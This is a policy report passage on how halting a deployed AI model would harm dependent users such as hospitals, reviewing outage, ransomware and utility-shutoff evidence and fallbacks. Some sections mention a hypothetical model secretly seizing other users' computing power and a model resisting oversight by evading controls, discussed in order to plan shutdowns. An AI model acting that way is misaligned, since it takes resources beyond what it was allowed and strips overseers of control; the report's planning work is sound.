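The best evidence that losing computers can kill patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of ransomware, which is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays the attackers. The study links a database of attacks on American hospitals to the records of patients with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

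The economists focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the hospital could no longer choose whether to admit them. But patients still in hospital on a given day are usually sicker than those who have just gone home, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the number of deaths the attack caused. The economists therefore measured the gap in death rates between the two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the same gap at hospitals that were not attacked.

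Neprash and colleagues found a remaining difference of 1.27 percentage points when they compared the attacked hospitals with similar ones elsewhere in the same state, and 1.40 points when they compared them with hospitals attacked later. For every 1,000 Medicare patients in hospital when an attack began, 13 or 14 more died there. About 3.7% of patients in the study died in hospital, so the attacks raised the death rate by more than a third. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the economists' estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the whole period, or about one a month.

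The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The first estimate has a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, and the draft had put the estimate at only 0.77. McGlave and colleagues also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died during an attack might have died within weeks anyway, or deaths may have been too few to detect a difference over the longer period.

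Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients whom attacked hospitals turned away, and Neprash and colleagues detected no extra deaths among patients already in the neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers emergency departments next to one attacked organisation. Confirmed strokes there rose from 22 before the attack to 47 during the attack and recovery, but the median wait for a brain scan stayed at 18 or 19 minutes.

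Straw and colleagues cite a more worrying result from a study of hospitals near an attacked one. Among patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The study covered one attack and a few dozen cardiac arrests, so a handful of patients could have changed the percentages greatly.

### Why an attack differs from a halt

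A ransomware attack on a hospital takes away far more than halting an AI model would. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and found attacks that disabled laboratories, scanners, telephones, drug records and equipment for radiation treatment. They also searched Reddit, where one poster reported four-hour delays to a blood test for heart attacks. Such posts are unverified and can't show how often something happens, but they help us understand how an attack could kill. A doctor may not know what to treat without a blood result, but can still examine and treat a patient without a note-writing tool.

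Attacks also tend to last longer than the 48 hours in the hospital example. Patient numbers at attacked hospitals took two or three weeks to recover, and staff had to deal with criminals who might still be inside their network. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the economists' figure, a rise of 1.27 percentage points in the death rate, to the invented hospital group. With all 1,200 beds full, that rise would mean about 15 extra deaths, but the group's patients would still have their records, scans and drugs.

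A halt could be worse than an attack in the number of organisations it affects at once. An attack usually hits one organisation, and its neighbours can take the overflow, but halting the model in the example would remove the triage tool from 41 hospital groups in the same minute.

In May 2017, a researcher found a way to switch off the WannaCry malware on the first day of the attack, which made it much shorter for many victims. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, estimated that infected English hospitals admitted 6% fewer patients that week and cancelled 13,500 appointments, losing work worth £5.9 million. They found no rise in deaths, but considered deaths a crude measure of harm.

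A Swedish breakdown is closer to the hospital example, because emergency departments lost an information system but kept their other equipment. In November 2017, a county's three emergency hospitals were without electronic records for 96 hours, during a planned update and the breakdown that followed it. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms were already surveying staff about their workload, so they could compare workload during the breakdown with that on normal days (*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, 2019).

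The effect on patients' waits varied widely. The median visit lasted 19 minutes longer than usual at the regional trauma centre and 76 minutes longer at a community hospital in Norrköping, where the number of patients per emergency bed rose from 0.71 to 1.59. At a small rural hospital in Motala, visits lasted about as long as before, but the share of staff ratings that indicated a high workload rose from 23% to 41%.

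The trauma centre added a doctor, a nurse and an assistant, and tracked patients on a spreadsheet. Motala used a whiteboard and added a doctor who did only triage during the day. Norrköping added a junior doctor but had no substitute for the electronic list of patients. Wretborn and colleagues caution that their study can't prove these differences caused the results. They did not measure deaths, and the staff had known about the planned part of the outage for more than a month.

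Smaller losses of service usually cause delays. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which surgical patients affected by a record-system outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. A hospital can reduce this disruption by scheduling shutdowns for quiet hours, since an outage would be much more disruptive in an emergency department on a Friday evening. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a 90-minute shutdown at 2 am in a hospital with 1,936 inpatients, during which doctors needed only 22 prescriptions from an emergency system.

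### What outages cost businesses

The most widely quoted estimate of business losses from the CrowdStrike failure is $5.4 billion. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, published it within a week. It covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix assigned $1.94 billion of it to healthcare companies, $1.15 billion to banks and $860 million to airlines. These figures come from a model of how much each company depended on the affected computers, not from the companies' accounts.

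Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million and later sued CrowdStrike for it. That figure is a rough check on Parametrix's estimate for all the large airlines together, and it is more than half of that total. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered much sooner from the same faulty update. How fast a company could recover seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the fault reached it.

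The failure at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, on 20 October 2025 was more like an AI halt. Two automated programs interfered with each other and left a central database in Virginia without a working internet address. Amazon repaired the database within about three hours, but services that depended on it took roughly 15 hours to recover fully. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity were among the services that failed.

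Parametrix estimated that this outage cost American companies $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models online risks for insurers, expected insurers to pay between $38 million and $581 million. That range is wide partly because many policies pay only for outages that last longer than a set number of hours.

Parametrix's estimates put the cost of the CrowdStrike failure at roughly ten times that of the Amazon outage, although they cover different sets of companies. One likely reason for the gap is that CrowdStrike's customers had to fix their crashed machines in person, while most of Amazon's could wait for Amazon to restore service. A halted AI model would be more like the Amazon case, since the developer can restore access for everyone. None of these estimates includes harm to people, so a cancelled operation would count only as the hospital's lost revenue.

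### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks over its use of personal data. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could use public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the work of Italian programmers with that of programmers in neighbouring countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Output here meant the chance that a developer would publish a new version of a program on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from a baseline of 2.4%, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

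A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared the work of more than 36,000 programmers in the four working days after the ban with their work on four days in the week before, and found no significant change in overall output. Programmers resolved fewer reported problems, and the chance of resolving one on a given day fell by almost a third, from a low base. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT, perhaps because the 2023 version often gave them wrong answers they didn't notice.

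The loss appears to do more harm over a longer period. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months that included the whole ban. They estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They also found that ChatGPT mainly raised the output of less experienced programmers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found over four days. Beginners might gain from a few days without a distracting or unreliable assistant and still fall behind over a month, but neither study tests that explanation.

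Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 9% lower than less exposed ones. Share prices reflect what investors expect, including further regulation, so this figure doesn't measure lost work.

All these results come from a ban that began when ChatGPT was four months old, and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a separate AI tool for writing code, and many Italians got round the ban by hiding their location. The ban therefore shows the effect of losing one new tool among several. A firm that has since given much of its programming to AI could lose far more than 6.4% of its output.

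### How far users depend on AI now

Researchers have measured how often AI services fail, but not how much harm the failures do. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) analysed incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, and found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. They also found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic followed weekly and monthly patterns. If failures are more common on working days, a yearly average would understate the disruption. There appears to be no study of how the June 2026 shutdown affected users' output.

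Surveys have the same gap. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, but we can infer little from this about how many could manage without it. For businesses, even the estimates of use differ widely. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. That autumn, the US Census Bureau estimated that about 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. The Census sample includes many very small firms, which probably explains much of the difference.

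Estimating dependence requires knowing which tasks stop without the model, how long they can wait, and whether the staff who used to do them are still there. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals to sort AI tools by how much harm their failure could do. Its lowest class includes tools that complete emails, and its highest includes AI that controls ventilators or insulin pumps.

These classes are only a rough guide to the harm from a halt, because a tool that stops can be safer than one that gives wrong answers. A doctor will notice if a note-writing tool produces nothing, but might not notice if it records the wrong dose. But a ventilator that stops could be as dangerous as one that makes a mistake.

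### When people lose the skill

Even a hospital with enough staff could have trouble if those staff have become worse at the work the AI was doing. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did examinations with or without it depending on the date.

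The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If lost skill caused the fall, about six more patients in every hundred went home with a growth that the doctor would previously have found.

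Other explanations are plausible. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors who had to work faster or were more tired might have missed more. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over many years.

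The AI-assisted examinations support this criticism. In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before it arrived. Since earlier trials generally found that such systems help doctors detect more adenomas, something else had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but it is weak evidence of how large that loss is.

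Loss of skill would also cause a different kind of harm from a sudden gap in staffing. An adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, so a hospital could recall patients examined during a halt, but a triage nurse's mistake can harm a patient within an hour. The nurses in the hospital example have been confirming or changing the model's suggestions, which may keep them in practice or teach them to agree with the model. Nobody has tested how accurately such nurses sort patients after the suggestions stop.

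### Triage, notes and messages

Of the hospital group's three uses, triage is where losing the model most clearly endangers life, mostly because of queues. Suppose patients arrive at random at an average of seven an hour in each department. With the model, triage takes four minutes per patient and the average wait for it is under two minutes. Without the model, triage takes eight minutes per patient. If nobody is waiting at 5 pm, the average wait by midnight would be about half an hour, according to queueing theory, and much longer on an unlucky evening.

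An experienced nurse would spot some of the sickest patients and bring them forward, but a serious infection can look like flu from across a waiting room. A second nurse in each department would bring the average wait back to a minute or two, so the danger depends mostly on how soon the group can get extra staff. The Swedish results suggest the same, because the hospital without a proper substitute for its patient list had the longest delays.

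Without the note-writing tool, doctors mainly lose time. They can write brief notes during the shift and complete them afterward, though the next doctor might miss something that a brief note left out. If they tried to write full notes as they went, patients would wait longer, because the tool saved the 24 doctors almost five doctors' worth of time.

Some of the most urgent cases could be among the patients' messages, even though reading these looks like the least urgent of the three tasks. The two nurses have 32 hours for 50 hours of reading, so they would read 64% of the messages by the end of the weekend. If the 60 urgent messages are spread evenly and the nurses read in order of arrival, about 22 would still be unread on Monday. Most of these would be about things like a prescription running out, but one might describe chest pain. The group could easily reduce this risk by putting a notice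 on its website telling patients with urgent symptoms to phone.

The studies show that most businesses face delays and lose money when a service stops suddenly. This can become dangerous if the business supplies something people need to stay alive, such as laboratory tests or emergency dispatch.

No study has measured the effect on patients when a hospital loses an AI tool after cutting the staff who used to do the work. Nor has any study measured what happens when every hospital in a region loses the same tool at once, so researchers don't know whether patients could still find room at a neighbouring hospital.

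## Whether an AI service can be reduced safely instead of cut off

A developer can often keep part of an AI service running safely if the danger comes from something its essential users don't need. The hospital's triage tool never has to write code for breaking into networks, so blocking that ability wouldn't harm its patients. But a reduced service is only dependable if someone has built and tested it before the emergency, and many organisations haven't done this.

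### Seven ways to reduce a service

The developer decides whether to throttle the service, block a capability, limit service to essential users, roll back to an earlier version or stop the service completely. The vendor and the hospital decide whether to switch to another supplier or hand work to people.

| Step | What it protects users from | Danger it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Losing the service altogether, if they send few requests | Misuse that needs only a few answers |
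| Removing one capability | Losing work unrelated to the danger | Requests worded to get round the block |
| Essential users only | Injury from a sudden loss, if they are on the list | Attackers using a listed customer's account; faulty answers |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Having to find a new supplier | Any weakness that both models share |
| Another supplier | Losing every model from one developer | The new model's own faults |
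| Handing work to people | Needing any AI service at all | Delay, tiredness and human error |
| Full stop | Harmful answers from the model | Harm from losing the service; misuse of copied weights |

Throttling works best against harms that grow with the volume of use, such as a flood of fraudulent messages. It does little to stop someone from using the service to write attack code, because one good answer may be all they need.

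The quickest way to remove a capability is to filter requests and answers, or to take away a tool such as web access, because neither requires changing the model. Retraining takes longer and may not fully remove the capability. O'Brien and colleagues note that training with human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.

A developer can roll back a service by redirecting requests to an earlier model. That model must already be running, with enough spare computers to handle the redirected requests.

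### Load shedding and circuit breakers

When too many users arrive, engineers can use load shedding, which means rejecting or delaying less important requests so that the important ones get through. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an example from Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025. Engineers were short of working computers, so they slowed jobs that customers had left in queues and kept capacity for programs whose users were waiting. An AI developer could similarly delay overnight report-writing to keep triage running, but only if it could tell the two kinds of request apart.

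A circuit breaker is software on the customer's side that stops calling a service after, say, five failed requests in a row and uses a fallback instead. Every minute or so it sends a test request, and it reconnects when one succeeds. Without a circuit breaker, the customer's software may keep retrying and make an overload worse. OpenAI reported that in one ChatGPT outage, retries and other automatic behaviour amplified an overload and kept the service from recovering smoothly.

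In the hospital, a circuit breaker could put the triage questions on the nurse's screen within seconds of a halt, but it wouldn't detect a model that kept responding with wrong answers. Automatic switching can also take working equipment out of service, as it did during the Amazon outage when health checks were unreliable. Engineers had to turn the automation off.

Restarting a service is also risky. One AWS system had so many servers to reconnect that the attempts timed out before they finished. Engineers had no established recovery procedure and took about three hours to restore the system, partly by limiting incoming work. A developer restoring a model on Monday should probably readmit customers in groups, starting with hospitals.

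### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Stopping a model that only answers questions leaves at worst an unfinished answer, but an agent may already have sent money or changed a prescription by the time it is stopped. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Engineers can always delete part of the agent's memory, but that doesn't reverse a payment.

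A common solution is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Engineers divide a long task into steps and, for each step, prepare an action that cancels its effect. If the task stops early, software runs the cancelling actions in reverse order. Several recent agent systems use versions of this method, according to *POLAR* (2026).

Some steps can't be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that software can reverse, those it can only make up for, such as a mistaken message that it follows with a correction, and those that are permanent, such as a completed financial settlement. Its proposed system shows users which steps it can't undo, so that they don't assume everything is back to normal.

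Suppose an agent has told a bank to pay a supplier $40,000 and is halted before the bank confirms. If someone sends the payment again, the supplier may receive $80,000. The safe procedure is to send nothing new, ask the bank what happened to the original payment, and give the answer to a person. A unique reference number on each payment also lets the bank reject a duplicate.

An agent stopped partway through a software change might have replaced only three of five files. Restoring the saved versions usually fixes this, but if another agent has edited one of the files since then, restoring it would erase that agent's work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording which agent made each change, so that engineers can undo one agent's task without disturbing another's.

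Clinical orders are more dangerous to interrupt. An agent halted while switching a patient from one blood thinner to another might have cancelled the old drug without ordering the new one. If it orders the new drug first, the patient could receive both, and software can't undo a dose once a nurse has given it. Keeping both changes as a draft until a doctor signs them together would be safer, because a halt before the signature would leave the old prescription in force.

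Cleanup software has to work without the model, because the halt has switched the model off. *Tracking State Footprints* assigns cleanup to ordinary software that follows fixed rules. Keeping the model out of cleanup matters even more if the agent's behaviour caused the halt, since nobody should then trust the agent to reverse its own actions.

Few agents have these protections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent systems, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that reversing effects outside the system, such as payments, is even rarer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit permission for any that can't be reversed.

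Keeping agents away from such actions is simpler. UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, gives its administrative agents no access to ordering and has people sign every order, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The triage tool in the example needs only a small precaution, which is for its software to add each patient to the queue on arrival, before the model rates the case's urgency. A halt may then leave a patient unranked, but the patient will still be in the queue.

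### The hospital's three jobs

Suppose the developer cuts off general access at 5 pm on Friday. The times below are based on the hospital having its paper forms available and being able to phone off-duty staff.

| Job | Fallback | Time to switch | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Another model that the vendor has already tested | Minutes | Some cases that the usual model would have ranked correctly |
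| Triage | Paper form, then a second nurse in each department | Minutes for the form; two hours for the nurse | Longer waits until the nurse arrives |
| Notes | Doctors write brief notes and finish them later | None | Missing details; 29 hours of unfinished writing |
| Messages | Keyword search, website notice and the two nurses | About an hour | A few urgent messages still unread on Monday |

The two hours before the second nurse arrives are the most dangerous for triage. If nobody is waiting at 5 pm, the average wait would reach about 20 minutes by 7 pm. Two nurses would then clear that backlog in roughly 20 minutes. The group could shorten the delay by asking one of the four doctors in each department to help with triage, as a Swedish hospital did in 2017.

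Brief notes would free doctors to do that. If a brief note takes four minutes instead of ten, writing the 42 notes each hour takes 168 minutes of doctors' time, only 42 minutes more than with the model. But the six minutes postponed for each patient add up to about 29 hours of writing by midnight.

A keyword search would help find the urgent messages, even though it would miss some that describe an emergency in unusual words. Suppose it picks out 300 of the 3,000 messages, including 50 of the 60 urgent ones. The nurses could read those in five hours and use their other 27 hours to read 60% of the rest. About four urgent messages would remain unread on Monday, compared with 22 if the nurses read everything in order of arrival.

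The developer could also keep some of the halted model's work going. For triage, the model only has to output one of, say, five urgency levels, and for message sorting, only "urgent" or "not urgent". A program between the model and the vendor could discard any other output. An attacker with the vendor's password would then get only one of a few fixed answers to each request, and would probably need thousands of requests to piece together even a short attack program.

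This arrangement would protect the two jobs where delay could injure someone. Nurses would lose the model's written reasons, and doctors would lose the note-writing tool because notes need free text. The developer and the vendor would have to build and test the arrangement in advance, and it would not help if the model's triage were at fault.

### How fallbacks fail

An older model is usually the easiest substitute, but it may share the problem, as Opus 4.8 did in June 2026. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. The company shuts the model down and keeps earlier models off until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

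Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models. Two models that give the same wrong answers aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same jailbreak, so the developer would still have to test for that.

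Two suppliers may depend on the same cloud company. Akamai, which competes with Amazon's cloud business, reported that during the October 2025 outage, written instructions for switching over by hand required Amazon tools that were also unavailable. Amazon's support centre moved to another region as planned, but a faulty component then blocked legitimate users from reaching it for almost three hours.

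Even an independent alternative can fail if everyone moves to it at once. Suppose one developer handles 40% of all requests and three others handle 20% each. If the largest stops and its users spread out evenly, each of the others receives two-thirds more requests. In June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity ran out of capacity after a surge in requests while ChatGPT was down, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

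ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes in September 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. An overlap doesn't prove that users leaving one service caused the outages at the others, and Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported no verified evidence that people moving from Claude had brought down ChatGPT in one such episode. A hospital vendor could reserve capacity with a second supplier, but it would have to pay for computers it hardly ever used.

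A substitute model may also respond differently to the same instructions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. In one upgrade, the average mathematics score rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the questions.

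A halt usually sends users back to an older model, which puts at risk the answers that the upgrade had improved. These made up between 6.7% and 17% of test questions, depending on the upgrade and the test. None of the tests involved triage, so a vendor would have to measure the effect there itself. Small differences in format can matter too, because hospital software might reject an answer with an extra line that a nurse could ignore. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below its predecessor under strict marking but almost the same when the marking ignored minor formatting errors.

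*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected two OpenAI models because they couldn't consistently produce the required format. It eventually chose two replacements, one for customers who needed to process files and another for most other work. Its old instructions worked "surprisingly well" on other models, so switching models doesn't always mean starting again.

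Testing a replacement still takes time. The software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time and later cut this to a couple of weeks, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). Either would be far too slow for a 48-hour halt, so the hospital can rely only on a model its vendor has already tested.

Few software projects seem to be that well prepared. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied code changes in open-source projects that had used models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google later retired. An estimated 82% of moves to a new model came after the old one had shut down, and only 9% of those late moves came within a week of the shutdown. Some of the projects may not have been in active use, and these were planned retirements, so hospital vendors might react faster to an emergency.

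In about 8% of the moves that Kim's team checked by hand, the software hid the error, which made the failure hard to notice. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A triage tool that handled a missing model the same way might mark every patient "not urgent", which would be much worse than showing an error.

About 3% of the projects already had software that could send requests to different models, but these projects moved after the shutdown almost as often as the others, so having the software evidently doesn't mean that anyone has prepared to use it. eWeek suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task with the fallback, without asking for new access or rewriting their instructions.

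An approved list of essential users can fail even if no attacker gets onto it. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, where a model takes other users' computing power, the company first keeps the service running for approved customers, but about 15% of their requests still get unrelated answers. In the hospital example, that rate would mean useless triage suggestions for about six patients an hour.

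### What hospitals do now

Hospitals already plan for computer failures. American health-data rules require a contingency plan for emergencies that damage systems holding patient records. The federal SAFER guides on the safe use of electronic records recommend paper forms, a read-only backup of the records and drills at least once a year. The group in the example does not meet the recommendation on drills, because its staff last practised fourteen months ago.

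These plans mainly cover the loss of the whole record system. If only the AI stops, the records still work, and staff may not realise that they should start a downtime procedure. A hospital could avoid this by writing a separate page for each AI tool, saying who declares it down and what replaces it.

Some hospitals, including Parkview Health in Indiana, now plan an AI tool's off switch before they launch it (Bruce, 2026, *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). Parkview also sorts its tools by risk. WakeMed in North Carolina has always kept a person between the AI and the patient, according to *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review). Keeping a person there probably makes it easier to return to manual work, provided the hospital still has enough people to do it.

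Yasir Tarabichi of MetroHealth in Cleveland told HealthLeaders that people in his field are much better at launching tools than at retiring them. He wants hospitals to decide in advance when they would stop using a tool.

An off switch inside the hospital lets staff protect patients from a faulty tool, but it doesn't help when the developer turns off a tool that works. Staff then need a practised way to carry on without it. Team8 (2026), a venture firm, describes American healthcare as having "interdependence without practiced fallback". Team8 invests in security companies, so it has a financial interest in the problem, but the Swedish outage also showed how much a workable substitute matters.

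A drill at one hospital can't show what would happen if 40 other groups lost the same tool. Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026), in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, propose shared monitoring, agreed alarm thresholds and rollback procedures that cover many hospitals. They also note that healthcare has no widely accepted way to match an AI system's safeguards to the severity of a failure, its potential spread and the available fallbacks.

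### Matching the step to the danger

When the danger is misuse of one capability, as in the hospital example, the developer should first try to block that capability. If the block fails, the developer can restrict essential users to fixed answers, such as urgency levels, and stop the service for everyone else.

If a flaw affects the whole model, such as a tendency to misjudge serious illness, keeping the service running for hospitals would expose to it the patients that the exemption was meant to protect. The developer should withdraw the model from medical work and offer an earlier one only after checking it for the same flaw. Until then, hospitals would need to rely on another supplier's model or their own staff.

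Stolen access often calls for a narrower step than a shutdown. If an attacker is using one customer's account, the developer can cancel that customer's credentials and issue new ones while everyone else keeps using the service. A hospital vendor should store a second set of credentials separately so that its own customers don't lose the service in the meantime. If the attacker has copied the model's weights, stopping the hosted service won't affect the copy.

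A model that resists oversight leaves the fewest safe options, because a reduced service depends on controls that the model may be able to evade. The developer should stop it completely, using controls that the model can't reach, and leave any unfinished tasks to people and ordinary software. It should also keep related models off until it has checked them. Meanwhile, hospitals would have to rely on their staff or on another developer's model.

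## How much notice users should get

Two hours' notice would give the hospital group in the example time to bring in a second triage nurse for every department, but attackers would have those two hours too. Regulators of electricity, telephones, medicines and banking have had to decide how much warning people should get before losing something they depend on. The closest precedent is in California, where electricity companies cut off customers' power to reduce the risk of wildfires.

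### The duty to serve

In American law, a public utility such as a water or power company generally has to serve everyone in its area who pays and follows its reasonable rules. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court set out what warning a city-owned utility must give customers before disconnecting them.

Willie and Mary Craft bought a house in Memphis that had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electricity meters. The city's utility sent them two bills a month and cut off their service five times in about a year. Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices, but nobody there explained the double billing or told her who could correct it. In its final notices, the utility told the couple only that they would lose service if they didn't pay by a certain date.

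The Court ruled, by six votes to three, that this was not enough. Tennessee law let a utility disconnect people only for good cause, so the Crafts had a legal entitlement to their service, and the city could not take it away without a fair procedure. Before cutting off service, the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them make their case to an employee who could correct it. The Court weighed how much the service matters to the customer, how likely a mistake is, whether another safeguard would prevent it, and what that safeguard would cost. It thought a lawsuit afterwards was a poor substitute, because losing an essential service for any length of time "works a uniquely final deprivation".

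The ruling does not bind a private AI developer, because the constitutional right to due process limits only governments. A hospital might try to use the ruling against a government that ordered a halt, but the hospital would first have to show that it was entitled to the model. A contract that offers the service "as available" probably does not entitle the hospital to it.

The Court's reasoning is still a useful guide to what a warning should contain. A chance to reply is valuable if the customer knows something that could change the decision, as Mary Craft did. The hospital can tell the developer that the model is sorting emergency patients, which the developer couldn't otherwise learn at 5 pm, even though the hospital can't say whether the researcher's evidence is sound. Even a very short warning should therefore include a phone number that critical users can call.

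People who need electricity for medical equipment have stronger protection. In 1978 Congress asked state regulators to consider barring utilities from disconnecting customers who couldn't pay when losing power would be especially dangerous to their health. In New York, a doctor's certificate of a medical emergency keeps the power on for 30 days, and the patient can renew it. It's easy to see why a patient's health outweighs an unpaid bill, but wildfire shutoffs are a harder case because leaving the power on could kill other people.

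### California's wildfire shutoffs

Power lines can start fires when strong winds knock them down or blow branches into them, so California's electricity companies switch off some lines in dry, windy weather. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, first issued guidance on these shutoffs in 2012 for San Diego's electricity company and extended it to the state's other investor-owned companies in 2018. CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022) compiles the requirements.

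A company may shut off power if it reasonably believes there is an "imminent and significant risk" that strong winds will topple its lines onto dry vegetation or blow vegetation into its equipment. It must treat a shutoff as a last resort, consider the alternatives, and weigh the lower fire risk against the danger of leaving people without power. The company has the burden of showing that the shutoff was necessary, but the Commission reviews shutoffs only afterwards, and only if it chooses to. As of June 2021, it had never reviewed whether a company was right to shut off power.

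The Commission also refused to set a fixed trigger. It rejected a proposal to forbid San Diego's power company from shutting off electricity at wind speeds below 91 miles an hour, because it would be extremely dangerous to prevent a shutoff when the company reasonably believed its lines were about to fall. Companies must publish the wind speeds and dryness levels they consider, but they can depart from them. An AI developer's thresholds would have to be less public, because attackers could exploit them.

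The Commission expects companies to follow this timetable whenever possible:

| Time | Who should receive notice |
|---|---|
| 48 to 72 hours before the shutoff | Emergency services, water and phone companies, and other public safety partners |
| 24 to 48 hours before | All other affected customers |
| 1 to 4 hours before, if possible | Everyone affected |
| When the power goes off | Everyone affected |
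| Just before the power returns | Everyone affected |
| When all power is back | Everyone affected |
| Within two hours of cancelling a planned shutoff | Everyone affected |

The warnings must include the expected start and likely length of the shutoff, and an estimated time or range of times for power to return. They should also include instructions for customers and the expected time of the next message.

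A company that misses these deadlines may still shut off the power. The Commission expects companies to use their judgment about safety even if they haven't completed the earlier steps. But within ten business days they must report what they missed and why, and explain any case in which customers had less than two hours' notice. An AI developer could accept the same arrangement, keeping its power to halt at any moment but having to explain to a regulator afterwards why a warning was short.

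Emergency hospitals are among the first to hear of a shutoff, and are still on the priority list in *PSPS Event Notifications* (2026), the message templates of Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian electricity company. Companies must keep at least two contacts for each hospital, nursing home, dialysis centre or other critical facility, including one who can be reached at any hour. They update these lists at least two months before each fire season. The Commission reminds them that the person who receives the bills may be the wrong one to call. Companies must also help each facility work out how long it could operate without grid power and whether it needs a generator, and tell it in writing who is responsible for supplying one.

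Customers whose medical equipment needs electricity can register for a special rate called medical baseline. The companies must try to confirm that these customers have received the warning, visiting them if necessary. During the shutoff, the companies open centres where people can charge medical devices. Once the danger has passed, they inspect the lines and must restore power within 24 hours unless that would be unsafe.

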